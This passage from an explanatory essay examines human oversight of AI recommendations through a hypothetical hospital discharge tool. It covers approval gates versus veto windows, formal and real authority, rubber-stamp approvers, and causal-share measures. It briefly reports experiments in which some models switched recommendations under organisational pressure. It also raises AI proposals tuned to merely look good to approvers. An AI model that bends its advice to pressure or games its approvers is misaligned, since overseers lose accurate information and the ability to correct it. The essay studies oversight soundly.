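# Who is in control when an AI recommends, a firm deploys and a person approves

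## The chain from recommendation to approval, and four senses of control

In AI-assisted decision-making, a computer system recommends what to do and a person approves or rejects the recommendation. Hospitals use such systems to sort patients, insurers use them to review claims, and software companies sell AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks) that ask their users for permission along the way. The approval usually serves as a safeguard. Engineers and lawmakers often call this keeping a "human in the loop", and the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. It is less clear whether the person who approves controls the result, because at least five parties have some influence on it and the word "control" has several meanings.

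### Who can change what, and when

The developer, which EU law calls the provider, builds and updates the AI system. It also chooses the data, the design, what the approver sees on the screen, and whether the system stops for approval. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that a developer can set how far an agent acts without its user independently of the agent's capability. For example, a very capable agent can still consult its user before every action.

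The AI system turns the facts of a case into a recommendation. It affects what happens, but it holds no rights or duties. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023), Porter, Ryan and colleagues exclude AI systems from moral responsibility because the systems cannot choose to act otherwise, and from legal responsibility because no legal system treats them as persons.

The deployer is the firm or public body that puts the system into use and sets the conditions under which its staff work with it. The deployer acts before a case arises, and again afterwards when it inspects the results and changes the settings. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) describes this as a cycle of design, use and inspection within the longer period in which the developer maintains the system.

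The approver is the person whose sign-off the process requires, or who may stop the decision, after the AI makes its recommendation. The approver usually has the least time of all the parties. The person affected, such as a patient or a claimant, can supply information beforehand and complain afterwards, but often has no part in the steps between.

A hypothetical hospital buys a tool that reads patients' records and recommends whether each patient can go home. The tool makes 1,000 recommendations, 800 of them "discharge" and 200 "keep in". Fifty are wrong, and would either send home a patient who needs care or hold a bed for one who doesn't. Nobody knows at the time which fifty are wrong. A doctor signs each recommendation before it takes effect.

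The hospital sets the threshold and the workload before the doctor opens the first file. The tool gives each patient a risk score, and the hospital picks the score at which "discharge" becomes "keep in". If it lowers that score, some of the 800 patients move from "discharge" to "keep in" without a doctor looking at them. Signing 1,000 files takes about 33 hours of a doctor's time at two minutes a file and about 167 hours at ten minutes, so the hospital's budget limits how closely anyone can read them.

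Other people in the building can change things that the signing doctor cannot. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) discuss a similar case, in which a tool looks for bleeding on head scans. Radiologists or emergency doctors review its flags and decide on treatment, a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and safety officers watch for a decline in the tool's performance. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of patterns across many cases, and compliance oversight, which enforces rules and contracts. The doctor in the invented hospital carries out only real-time oversight. If most of the fifty errors concern, say, patients who live alone, a doctor signing one file at a time will probably miss the pattern, and someone has to collect the results of many discharges to find it.

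### Four questions inside the word "control"

*Who has the right to decide?* In the hospital it is the doctor, because the rules require a doctor's signature. This is formal authority, the recognised right to make or reverse a decision. Someone else may hold real authority, which is effective control over what is decided.

*Whose judgment changes the outcome?* Suppose the doctor signs all 1,000 recommendations as they come. The doctor still has the right to decide, but every patient gets what the tool recommended, including the 50 errors. Now suppose the doctor overrides 100 recommendations, ten of which were wrong. The doctor's judgment has changed 100 outcomes, but it has made the results worse overall. With only two options, reversing a correct recommendation produces an error, so ten errors disappear, 90 new ones appear, and the total rises from 50 to 130.

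*Who could know and act in time?* Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, offer the most exact answer. They start from the aim of reducing risk and derive four conditions for an effective overseer:

- causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects;
- epistemic access, enough knowledge of the situation to recognise a risk and know what would reduce it;
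- self-control, the ability to decide on an action and carry it through, which includes being able to keep paying attention;
- fitting intentions, which here means wanting to reduce the risk.

Requiring causal power rules out what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or an objection that the organisation routinely ignores. The doctor in the example has causal power, since a refusal keeps the patient in bed. But with two minutes and a summary screen, the doctor may well lack epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues also hold that the first three conditions are together enough for moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person who also intends to do the job. If they are right, a doctor who could not have recognised the bad recommendation was not an effective check on it and is also a poor candidate for blame.

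*Who set the terms on which the others act?* Mostly the hospital, and to a lesser extent the developer. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that developers, deployers and users should share the work of oversight, but that the burden currently falls almost entirely on users. They want developers to build in deliberate pauses and displays that help people keep track of what an agent is doing. They want deployers to rotate staff, train them to notice fatigue, and preserve the skills that automation erodes. Their paper is about AI agents, and its evidence comes largely from coding tools and chatbots, so the size of the problem may be different in a hospital. The division of labour still applies there, because a doctor on the ward cannot set the hospital's rotation policy.

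Setting the terms is also a limited kind of control. The manager who allows two minutes a file affects how many of the fifty errors somebody is likely to catch, but does not choose which patients go home.

### Responsibility, accountability and liability

People often use "moral responsibility", "accountability" and "legal liability" as if they meant control, but each means something else. Porter and colleagues define the basic form of moral responsibility as belonging to someone who helped to cause an outcome, could practically have chosen otherwise, and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. *Accountability in artificial intelligence* (Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, 2023) defines accountability as a duty to justify one's conduct to a body that can ask questions and pass judgment. Legal liability is exposure to a legal sanction, such as punishment or an order to pay compensation.

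Any of these can fall on a party that had little control over the particular decision. An employer may have to pay for an employee's negligence, and *What's my role?* (2024) points out that a party can bear such vicarious responsibility without having contributed to the harm. Causation does little to show who was in control either. Porter and colleagues suggest counting something as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the result. When a patient goes home too early, the doctor's signature passes that test, and the tool's score and the hospital's threshold may pass it too.

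### Levels of automation

The usual way to describe how people and machines share a task is a scale. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely operated undersea vehicles, introduced a ten-level scale that still shapes the field. It runs from the person doing everything, at the bottom, to the computer deciding everything and ignoring the person, at the top. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens refined the idea by splitting a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. The hospital's tool does much of the gathering and analysis and proposes an action, but people still carry out the discharge.

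Feng and colleagues propose a newer scale for AI agents, with five levels named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Their approver has a narrower job than the hospital's doctor, because the agent contacts the user only when it cannot proceed alone or is about to do something consequential. They warn that users at this level may lose interest and become rubber stamps who almost never refuse. They also observe that an agent that needs only a simple approval to do something dangerous poses much the same risk as one that needs no approval. Companies have begun to use the scale in practical guidance. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), for example, adopts it and calls for stricter governance as the level rises.

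Such scales are often criticised for having only one dimension. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) rejects the assumption that more automation must mean less human control, and proposes measuring the two separately so that designers can aim for high levels of both. That seems right for the hospital. A tool that gathered more of the patient's history and let the doctor question each part of the score would be more automated, and would probably give the doctor more control.

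### Approval gates and veto windows

Baum and Laux have a different objection, which concerns the step from level 5 to level 6 of the ten-level scale. At level 5 the computer "executes that suggestion if the human approves", so nothing happens unless someone acts. At level 6 the computer gives the person a limited time to object and then acts by itself unless someone stops it. Baum and Laux argue that this step, which the scale treats as one increment among others, changes the person's role in kind, because an approval gate is replaced by a veto window.

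Suppose an emergency keeps the doctor off the ward all afternoon. Under the hospital's actual rule, the files pile up and nobody goes home. If each recommendation instead took effect after thirty minutes unless the doctor objected, every patient the tool marked for discharge would go home, including the ones it marked wrongly. The doctor has the same screen and the same power to refuse under both rules, but the effect of doing nothing is different.

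Changing the time allowed does not remove the difference between a veto and an approval. If the hospital extends the veto window from thirty minutes to three hours, the doctor has a better chance of catching an error, but patients still leave when the doctor does nothing. If it cuts the time for each approval to ten seconds, the approvals get worse, but the process still cannot finish without them. In Baum and Laux's terms, a person at a gate is necessary for every output, whereas a person with a veto is necessary only for the outputs they change. The two roles therefore differ whenever nobody refuses, even though a refusal looks the same in both.

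A person's role depends on the decision in question. Baum and Laux give the example of a self-driving car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but reroutes around traffic by itself unless the driver overrides it. Similarly, a hospital patient who is already in bed stays there until someone arranges a discharge, so the patient stays if the doctor withholds a signature from either a "discharge" or a "keep in" recommendation. Both recommendations need a signature to count as decisions, but the signature determines where the patient sleeps that night only for the 800 patients recommended for discharge.

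The gate is commonly called "human-in-the-loop" and the veto window "human-on-the-loop", but writers use these labels inconsistently. In *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a human in the loop does the task in place of the AI, and a human on the loop reviews the AI's output and may modify it. The hospital's doctor would be "on" the loop by that definition but "in" it by Baum and Laux's. The terms "gate" and "window" avoid this confusion.

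Baum and Laux count a mandatory sign-off as a gate "however routine" it is. A doctor who signs 1,000 files without reading them is still at a gate, since no patient would have gone home without the signatures. The definition includes people who contribute no thought because it describes causal structure, and Baum and Laux treat the quality of the person's work separately. To meet their definition of a human overseer, someone must be systematically prepared to monitor the system and intervene, and in a position to do so, in order to reduce the risks substantially. A person who clicks "approve" every time without judgment does not meet that standard. Baum and Laux also leave aside the more demanding philosophical idea of meaningful human control, which requires that a system respond to the relevant human reasons and that its acts trace back to a person who understands it.

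A weaker causal position can therefore come with better oversight. The doctor who signs everything is necessary for all 1,000 decisions but prevents no errors. A colleague who has only a veto, but also has time, good information and a warning when a case looks unusual, might stop thirty of the fifty wrong recommendations and none of the correct ones. That colleague would be necessary for only thirty outcomes but would cut the errors from fifty to twenty.

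Baum and Laux define oversight as a corrective role outside the main chain of decision, so a doctor who reads every file carefully before signing has to occupy two roles at once. This part of their scheme is less convincing, because it is an awkward way to describe a single act of reading and refusing. Their reason for it still has some force, since a person whose action keeps the process moving may lose the distance needed to judge it. They suggest giving someone else the job of reviewing patterns of decisions, or designing the system to show where the approver's judgment departs from an independent benchmark. Another possibility is anticipatory oversight, in which people set limits before the system acts and revise them after inspection. In the hospital, a senior doctor who signs nothing could compare each month's discharges with the patients who came back, and ask for a different threshold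 or more minutes per file.

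## The right to decide and effective control over the decision

The doctor in the invented hospital has formal authority over all 1,000 recommendations, but the doctor's real authority depends largely on what he or she knows about each patient. Aghion and Tirole (1997) gave the standard economic account of how formal and real authority are related in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. They wanted to explain why people who can always overrule a subordinate often control very little, as when top executives approve whatever their divisions propose.

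### The Aghion and Tirole model

A principal, who holds the right to decide, relies on an agent to find and recommend a project. There are at least three projects, and they all look alike until someone investigates. Doing nothing is worth zero, and the principal's favourite project is worth B to the principal. The agent's favourite is worth αB to the principal on average. The number α (alpha), which is above 0 and at most 1, measures how well the agent's favourite suits the principal.

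Both parties then investigate. The principal learns what every project is worth with probability E, and the agent does so with probability e. Each can raise that probability by working harder, at a cost. There are three possible results:

- With probability E, the principal knows the projects and picks the one worth B, whatever the agent recommended.
- With probability (1 − E)e, only the agent knows them. The agent recommends its own favourite, the principal approves, and the principal gets αB on average.
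- With probability (1 − E)(1 − e), neither knows anything and nothing happens.

The principal's expected payoff is therefore

E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E),

where g(E) is the cost of the principal's effort.

An uninformed principal has three choices. Rejecting the proposal yields zero. Picking a different project blindly is worse, because at least one project is very bad. Approving yields αB on average, which is more than zero, so the principal approves. The agent then has real authority, which happens with probability (1 − E)e.

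In the hospital, the doctor is the principal, the tool is the agent, and a project is a plan for a patient. Suppose B is 100, e is 0.9 and α is 0.8, and the doctor gets busier.

| Chance that the doctor is informed (E) | Tool's real authority, (1 − E)e | Doctor's payoff before effort costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 97.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 86.0 |
| 0.05 | 0.855 | 73.4 |

The doctor has the same right to refuse in every row. If the tool held that right instead, the doctor's payoff would be 81 when E is 0.9 and 72.5 when E is 0.05. Holding the right therefore adds 16.2 to the payoff of a doctor who knows the patients but only 0.9 to that of one who doesn't. Aghion and Tirole explain that who holds the right matters only when both parties are informed, because otherwise one follows the other.

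These figures hold e fixed at 0.9. In the full model, a subordinate works harder when the boss interferes less, which makes up for some of the boss's lost control. A finished software tool performs the same whether or not the doctor keeps reading, so fixing e seems reasonable here, although a developer might invest more in a product whose advice customers follow.

The doctor is also worse off if a risk-scoring tool produces a score for every patient, unlike Aghion and Tirole's agent, which admits ignorance when it has learned nothing. Suppose that in the 10% of cases where the tool has no useful information, it recommends something that causes the doctor a loss of 200. The busiest doctor's payoff then falls from 73.4 to 54.4. The doctor still does better by signing blindly than by refusing everything, as long as the loss in those cases is below 720.

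Aghion and Tirole mention one way an uninformed principal can still use formal authority. If one project would do real harm and the agent can prove that its proposal is a different project, the principal can withhold approval until the agent proves it. A doctor who cannot judge a whole recommendation could similarly refuse to sign until the record shows that a particular danger is absent.

### What shifts real authority to the proposer

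Overload is the most obvious factor. A manager with more subordinates has less attention for each, so E falls for all of them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly notes that the capacity to review code does not grow when AI agents write more of it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) calls for finding out how many agents one expert can reliably oversee without too much fatigue. An employer can create overload deliberately, as when an insurer sets targets for how many claims a reviewer must close. Aghion and Tirole show that some overload is good for a firm because a boss who is too busy to interfere encourages subordinates to show initiative, but that benefit largely disappears when the subordinate is software.

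Urgency has a similar effect. In Aghion and Tirole's version, the principal can approve now and collect αB per hour, or keep investigating in the hope of collecting B per hour. Suppose that α is 0.8 and that an investigation initially finds the answer at a rate of once every two hours. If we ignore discounting, the principal should approve without checking whenever the decision will matter for less than eight hours. Starting the investigation late makes this worse. Aghion and Tirole observe that company directors who first look into a matter when the annual report arrives usually have to accept it. A doctor who first sees a patient's file with the recommendation attached is in much the same position.

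Good performance measurement also gives the agent more real authority. A firm that can measure profit can pay the agent based on it, which gives the agent more reason to find a good project and the principal less reason to check. Software does not respond to bonuses, but a developer can train it towards measured results, and a good score may reassure the person who checks its recommendations. In the example, becoming informed is worth (1 − αe)B, or 28, to the doctor. If α and e both rose to 0.95, it would be worth about 10. A doctor who reads less because the tool has improved may be choosing sensibly, provided the score covers the errors that matter.

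The effect of having several principals is harder to predict. When they share the benefit of checking, each may leave the work to the others. For example, one doctor working alone might read half the files closely, while two doctors might each read a quarter. If they pick files independently, the chance that at least one of them has closely read a given file is about 44%, compared with 50% for the doctor working alone. But if close reading becomes much more tiring as the hours pass, two doctors may catch more errors than one doctor would. Principals who want different things may each check harder, or the agent may play them off against each other.

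An AI approval chain also has superiors at different levels. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, describes vendors who set a model's values in training, organisations that configure prompts and workflows, and users who ask questions and apply judgment. An organisation that buys a commercial model can change its own configuration but cannot undo the vendor's training. Park calls this "stacked delegation". An employer can use training or rewards to correct a subordinate's poor judgment, but the approver and the deployer may both lack that power over the model.

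### When a better AI makes the person less careful

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal investigates projects personally. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020), the principal is a firm that uses an AI to investigate, and the agent is an employee with their own preferences. The AI finds the firm's best project with probability E, and the firm chooses whether the AI or the employee makes the final decision.

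If the employee's effort were fixed, the firm would always let the AI make the final decision, because the AI's choice is worth B and the employee's only αB. But employees have less reason to investigate if the AI will often overrule them, so the firm may do better to leave the decision to an employee whose preferences are close to its own. An approval chain does this, but it only partly solves the problem. Even an employee who makes the final decision investigates less as the AI improves, because they can fall back on its recommendation.

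This is why a firm might prefer a less reliable AI. Athey and colleagues give a simple case where the AI has the final say. With B at 100 and α at 0.8, the firm gets 80 without an AI, because the employee investigates fully. With an AI that finds the best project 37.5% of the time, the firm gets 68.75. Below that rate, every improvement in the AI makes the firm worse off. The AI has to succeed 75% of the time before the firm is back at 80, and at 90% the firm gets 90.8. These thresholds depend on how strongly the employee's effort responds to the AI's reliability. If effort barely changes, or the employee's preferences are far from the firm's, the firm always wants the better AI.

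Athey and colleagues also describe an "antagonistic" AI, whose recommendations the employee dislikes so much that they work harder to avoid needing them. Such an AI might be profitable in theory, but a hospital would find it hard to justify using one.

An experiment with recruiters supports the basic mechanism. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and choose candidates for interview on mathematical ability alone, then checked their choices against test scores. Some recruiters worked without AI, and the rest knew whether their AI tool was perfect, about 85% accurate or about 75% accurate. Recruiters with higher-quality AI put in less effort and judged less accurately than those with lower-quality AI, and this effect came mainly from the more experienced recruiters. Recruiters earned a bonus for accuracy, so some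 put in less effort even when it could cost them money. But this was a one-hour task with a single criterion, and a doctor who knows the patients may behave differently.

It can be rational for a reviewer to put in less effort. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a reviewer who accepts the AI's advice unless their own accuracy exceeds the AI's by more than a certain margin. That margin is the cost of effort divided by the sum of the reward for being right and the penalty for being wrong. If effort costs 1 and the reward and penalty are 5 each, the margin is ten percentage points, so a reviewer who would be right 85% of the time accepts advice that is right 80% of the time.

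Paying people to stay alert gets more expensive as the AI improves. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, calls this result by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon the human-AI contracting paradox. Suppose a doctor reviews an AI tool's recommendations, and the hospital can observe only whether the final decision was right and pays the doctor a bonus if it was. Checking a file takes effort the doctor values at $1 and catches any error. If the tool is wrong in 5% of cases, checking raises the chance of a bonus by five percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $20 to make checking worthwhile. If the tool is wrong in 0.5% of cases, the bonus must be at least $200, and the hospital pays it on nearly every file. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) notes that the paradox arises under certain payment schemes, so a hospital that could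 pay directly for caught errors might avoid it.

Firms may respond by giving up on careful review. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) models an AI that makes acceptable work much easier but careful work only a little easier. In the model, some firms replace jobs that demand judgment with narrower, lower-paid ones. The Wharton article recommends a more attractive remedy, an AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, so that reviewers know where to look for errors.

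### Choosing which option the approver sees

An informed principal in Aghion and Tirole's model can pick any project, but many approvers can only accept or reject the one in front of them. This gives the proposer another kind of power, which Romer and Rosenthal (1978) studied in local votes on public spending in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*. An "agenda setter", such as a school board, proposes a budget and wants it to be as large as possible. If voters reject it, a fallback budget applies, which in some Oregon school districts was zero.

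Romer and Rosenthal show that a worse fallback lets the setter get a larger budget approved. In one of their examples, a highway department wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more voters will agree to spend on the new one, even if they all know they would prefer a cheaper design that nobody offers them.

Suppose there are three possible care plans for a patient, which the doctor values at 90, 60 and 30. If the doctor rejects the proposed plan, the patient waits another day without one, which the doctor values at 20. A system that favours the cheapest plan proposes the one worth 30. The doctor approves it, but would have picked the one worth 90 if given the choice. If the hospital raised the value of the fallback to 50, say by giving doctors time to write a plan themselves, the system would have to propose a plan worth at least 60 for the doctor to approve it.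 The doctor has the same right to refuse in both cases, but refusing now leads to a better outcome.

The difference between vetoing and choosing matters less for the hospital's discharge tool, which has only two possible answers, so rejecting "discharge" means choosing "keep in". It matters much more when an AI writes a treatment plan or a computer program, because the approver may never learn what the alternatives were.

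Offering several options helps, but someone still chooses which ones to offer. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) reports that, in some circumstances, controlling the agenda alone appears to be enough to control a group's decision. Park applies this idea to AI, arguing that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even though managers still sign off.

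### Can an AI have a divergent preference?

An obvious objection is that a division manager may want a bigger budget or an easier life, whereas a risk score has no interests of its own. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) accepts that the vocabulary of delegation applies to AI agents, but singles out the assumption that the agent has its own interests.

The objection is right about motives, but the model's main result depends on α being below 1, not on motives. This means that what the system proposes differs on average from what the approver would choose with full information, which can happen for several reasons.

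Choosing the training objective gives a developer some control over the decision. A developer might train the discharge tool to predict whether a patient will return within thirty days, because that is easy to measure. A patient who copes badly at home but never comes back then counts as a success. Giving an AI the correct objective requires someone to define the principal's aims and put them into digital form, which Athey and colleagues acknowledge is difficult.

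Park's experiments show how much training can change what a model favours. Park asked models to rank five groups by priority in business decisions. A version of Meta's Llama model without the vendor's later training put shareholders first in 69% of its answers and customers first in 8%. After that training, the figures were 28% and 42%. A manager who relied on the model would get different advice after the training, whether or not the model cares about customers.

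A deployer can also build its own interests into the recommendations through the threshold it sets. If a hospital short of beds lowers the threshold for recommending discharge, the recommendations will reflect the shortage, and the doctor may read them as purely medical advice. Outsiders can also skew recommendations in their own favor. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) simulates shopping assistants whose choices depend partly on where a product appears in a list, which lets platforms and sellers profit at the shopper's expense. When shoppers ignored a random 20% of the recommendations and picked the best product themselves, the harm fell by only 20%. They would presumably have done better if they could tell which recommendations to distrust.

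Drift is different because it need not benefit anyone. If the hospital starts to admit older patients, a tool that suited the doctor last year may suit the doctor less now, and α falls without anyone choosing it. A doctor who still trusts last year's α will check too little.

The lack of motives makes some problems easier, because a fixed scoring tool will not hide a file or flatter a doctor to sway a decision. But it also cannot learn the doctor's purposes through informal conversation. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* points out that human subordinates pick up a manager's reasons through training and conversation, and that people have to make those reasons explicit in advance for an AI agent.

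### Powerful and powerless rubber stamps

An approver who never refuses may still have a great deal of power, because the proposer may never make bad proposals if it expects them to fail. An approver who would sign almost anything is powerless. Both have an approval rate of 100%. The approver's causal share, the part of the variation in outcomes that the AI's output does not explain, would also be zero in both cases.

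An approver who rarely checks can still deter bad proposals if the proposer loses enough when caught. Suppose a proposer would gain 10 by getting a bad proposal through and lose 100 if the approver caught it. If the approver checks just over one proposal in eleven, the proposer should expect to lose by trying. Aghion and Tirole's basic model leaves out this deterrent, because an overruled agent loses only its favourite project. They contrast it with models of monitoring, where both sides know in advance what counts as wrong, as with tax evasion, and where more checking improves behaviour. They also describe a superior who builds a reputation for intervening only in important matters, and distinguish this restraint from rubber-stamping.

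Critics of American regulatory agencies pointed to rare hearings and cursory budget reviews as evidence that Congress had lost control of them. Weingast and Moran disputed this in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*, using the example of the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection and competition agency. An agency that anticipates what Congress wants gives it little reason to hold hearings. In a later article, they tested both accounts against the agency's behaviour and found evidence of systematic congressional influence. According to a student summary, Wikisum's *Moe*, the political scientist Terry Moe objected that such theories assume control and then illustrate how it might work, which shows only that control is possible.

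Moe's objection applies equally to a hospital that defends its doctors' 100% approval rate by saying that the tool already reflects their views. That may be true, but the hospital needs evidence other than the approval rate. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* similarly criticizes reports of how much AI-written code passes through human review, since volume does not show whether the reviewers changed any verdict. Aghion and Tirole suggest looking at whom the decisions benefit. They also warn that anyone who counts overrulings must correct for proposals the agent never made because it expected them to fail.

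The most direct test of an approver's power is to change what the approver will accept and see whether the proposals change. Suppose the doctors announce that they will no longer approve discharging patients who live alone unless there is a home visit. If the hospital adjusts the tool so that it stops recommending such discharges, the approval rate will return to 100% and the doctors will have shown that they have power over the decision. If the recommendations keep coming and the doctors go back to signing them, the doctors had very little power over it.

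A hospital can also test whether refusal is a real possibility by adding some plainly wrong recommendations to the queue, with safeguards for the patients. Mitchell and colleagues propose less intrusive signs. One is whether the reviewer disagrees with the AI less over time or as cases get more complex, which may mean that the reviewer is giving in rather than that the AI is improving. Another is whether the reviewer asks for more information when the stakes are higher. These signs show whether the approver is paying attention, which a powerful rubber stamp must do at least occasionally, but not whether the proposer has responded.

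Whether an AI system can respond to a possible refusal depends on how people built it and what information it receives. A fixed risk score gives the same result whether the doctor is strict or careless, so only the people who set the threshold or update the tool can anticipate a refusal. If a developer trains a system on past approvals and refusals, its proposals will tend to move towards what approvers accept. That could make the approvers powerful, but it could also produce proposals that merely look good to them. An AI agent that can read its approver's instructions and earlier refusals might adjust its proposals within a single task.

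Park's other experiment tested a similar question, whether models change a recommendation under pressure from the organisation. In one scenario, contamination at a food plant is below the legal limit but rising, and the model must recommend either continuing or halting production. Park described shareholder demands, a financial crisis or competition, and counted how often a model's majority answer switched away from the option its training favoured. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini switched in 25% of cases and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 in 1.7%. These were small models even when Park tested them, and the public may want a food company's adviser to refuse to switch. None of the prompts included an approver who might reject the recommendation. A direct test would give an agent the same task several times, vary only what it knows about the person who must approve the result, and compare the proposals.

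## How much the approver's judgment changes the outcome

Some approvers influence results without ever refusing, because proposers avoid proposing what those approvers would reject. Other approvers have influence only if their judgment sometimes changes the outcome. The simplest check is to ask whether the outcome would have been different if the approver had judged differently.

The doctor in the invented hospital passes this test on every file, even when signing without reading, so the test mostly confirms that the doctor has an effective right to refuse. The tool also passes when the doctor signs whatever appears on the screen, because a different recommendation would then have produced a different result.

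### Pivotal votes

The test has the opposite problem when several people decide together. Suppose three doctors decide a discharge by majority vote, and all three vote yes. None of them could have changed the result alone, so the test implies that nobody made a difference.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, replace the yes-or-no answer with a degree of responsibility. The degree is 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of other changes that would make a person's choice decisive. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) uses an eleven-voter election as an example. If the winner gets six votes to five, each of the winner's voters is already decisive, so N is 0 and the degree is 1. If the winner gets all eleven votes, five other people would have to switch first, so the degree is 1/6. Each of the three doctors has a degree of 1/2, because one colleague would have to switch.

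These degrees can add up to more than 1, since each of the six winning voters in the close election has a degree of 1. Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which is roughly the degree of responsibility a person should have expected given what they believed. If a doctor whose signature is decisive believes there is a 5% chance that a discharge will harm the patient, the doctor's degree of blame for the harm is 0.05.

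Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, argue that this pivotality measure does not suit people who work with machines. It looks back at one known set of actions and one outcome, but a designer needs to know how much a person will contribute on average over many future cases, each partly subject to chance. People and machines also depend on each other in a way that the voters in the example do not. The doctor reads the tool's recommendation before choosing, so it already partly shapes the choice.

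### Causal share

Douer and Meyer propose a different measure, the causal share. If X is the person's choice and Y is the AI's output, then

causal share = H(X|Y) / H(X) = (H(X,Y) − H(Y)) / H(X).

H stands for entropy, which measures how uncertain someone is about a result before seeing it. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a guaranteed result has 0. The tool's recommendations have an entropy of about 0.72 bits, less than a coin toss, because anyone who guesses "discharge" will be right four times out of five. H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about the doctor's choice that remains once we know the recommendation, and H(X,Y) is the uncertainty about the choice and the recommendation together. The share is 0 if the recommendation always determines the choice and 1 if it gives no information about the choice.

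Suppose the doctor departs from a random 10% of recommendations. The doctor then chooses "discharge" for 74% of patients, so H(X) is about 0.83 bits. Knowing the recommendation still leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the doctor's choice, so the doctor's causal share is 0.47/0.83, or about 0.57. A doctor who departs at random from 1% of recommendations has a share of 0.11, and one who ignores the tool and tosses a coin has a share of 1. Entropy gives rare events a lot of weight, so a share of 0.11 does not mean that the doctor decides 11% of the cases.

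Douer and Meyer apply the measure to a model of a weapon system that labels each object as a target or a non-target. An operator with some separate information then decides whether to fire. The operator's share shrinks as the system gets better at telling targets from other objects. It falls below 20% once the system's sensitivity is more than twice the operator's, and is close to zero once it is more than three times the operator's. They conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile".

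The operator's share rises again if the system and the operator weigh mistakes differently. When the system is three times as sensitive as the operator, the operator's share is below 10% if they weigh mistakes similarly, but 40% to 50% if they weigh them very differently. A large operator's share can therefore be a warning that the system is optimizing for the wrong goal.

The measure also gives the same result for an approval gate and a veto window if the person makes the same choices in both. Douer and Meyer conclude from this that the two arrangements differ less than people commonly think. But their model leaves out time, so it does not cover what happens when the person fails to respond.

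### Influence and benefit

The coin-tossing doctor has the largest possible causal share but exercises no judgment, so the measure counts noise as control. The table compares doctors who each handle the hospital's 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. The figures for the random doctors are averages, and the last two rows assume that "discharge" and "keep in" recommendations are wrong equally often.

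| What the doctor does | Causal share | Errors caught | Correct recommendations overturned | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Departs at random from 1% | 0.11 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 59 |
| Departs at random from 10% | 0.57 | 5 | 95 | 140 |
| Tosses a coin | 1 | 25 | 475 | 500 |
| Reverses thirty of the wrong ones | 0.26 | 30 | 0 | 20 |
| Reverses all fifty of the wrong ones | 0.37 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

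The doctor who overrides 10% of recommendations at random nearly triples the number of errors, yet has a larger share than the perfect reviewer.

A person's causal share is zero if anyone who knew the recommendation could predict the person's choice. This would be true of a doctor who always did the opposite of what the tool recommended, and of one who examined every patient carefully and happened to agree with the tool each time. Douer and Meyer describe their measure as the person's *unique* contribution, which fits the second case, but the measure therefore cannot distinguish independent agreement from obedience.

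Douer and Meyer's theoretical figures assume a perfectly rational person who makes the best use of all the information available. Such a person departs from the AI's output only for good reason, so a larger share means that the person has more to add. A share calculated from what real people did is harder to interpret, because carelessness and insight both raise it.

You can tell whether an approver helps only by counting both the errors the approver caught and the correct recommendations the approver overturned. If all mistakes are equally bad, overrides help when more than half of them are right. But some mistakes are often worse than others. Suppose that sending home a patient who needs care is five times as bad as keeping a healthy patient in hospital. Changing a "discharge" recommendation to "keep in" then helps on average if more than one in six of those changes is right. If a needless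 stay counts as one unit of harm, a doctor who makes 100 such changes, 20 of them right, prevents 100 units of harm and causes 80, even though the number of errors rises by 60.

The hospital also has to find out which recommendations were wrong, which is harder than counting overrides. A patient who stays in bed unnecessarily may look like one who recovered well. It would take clinical studies to find out how many errors a real doctor would catch.

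### Two experiments with students

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested whether people's actual causal share matches the prediction. (This paper misprints the H(Y) in the earlier paper's formula as H(X).) In the first experiment, 60 students at Tel Aviv University acted as factory quality inspectors. Each saw a rectangle on a screen and had to decide whether it came from a group of mostly shorter "intact" items or mostly longer "defective" ones. The two groups overlapped in length, so nobody could be right every time. A red or green light showed what an automated system had concluded.

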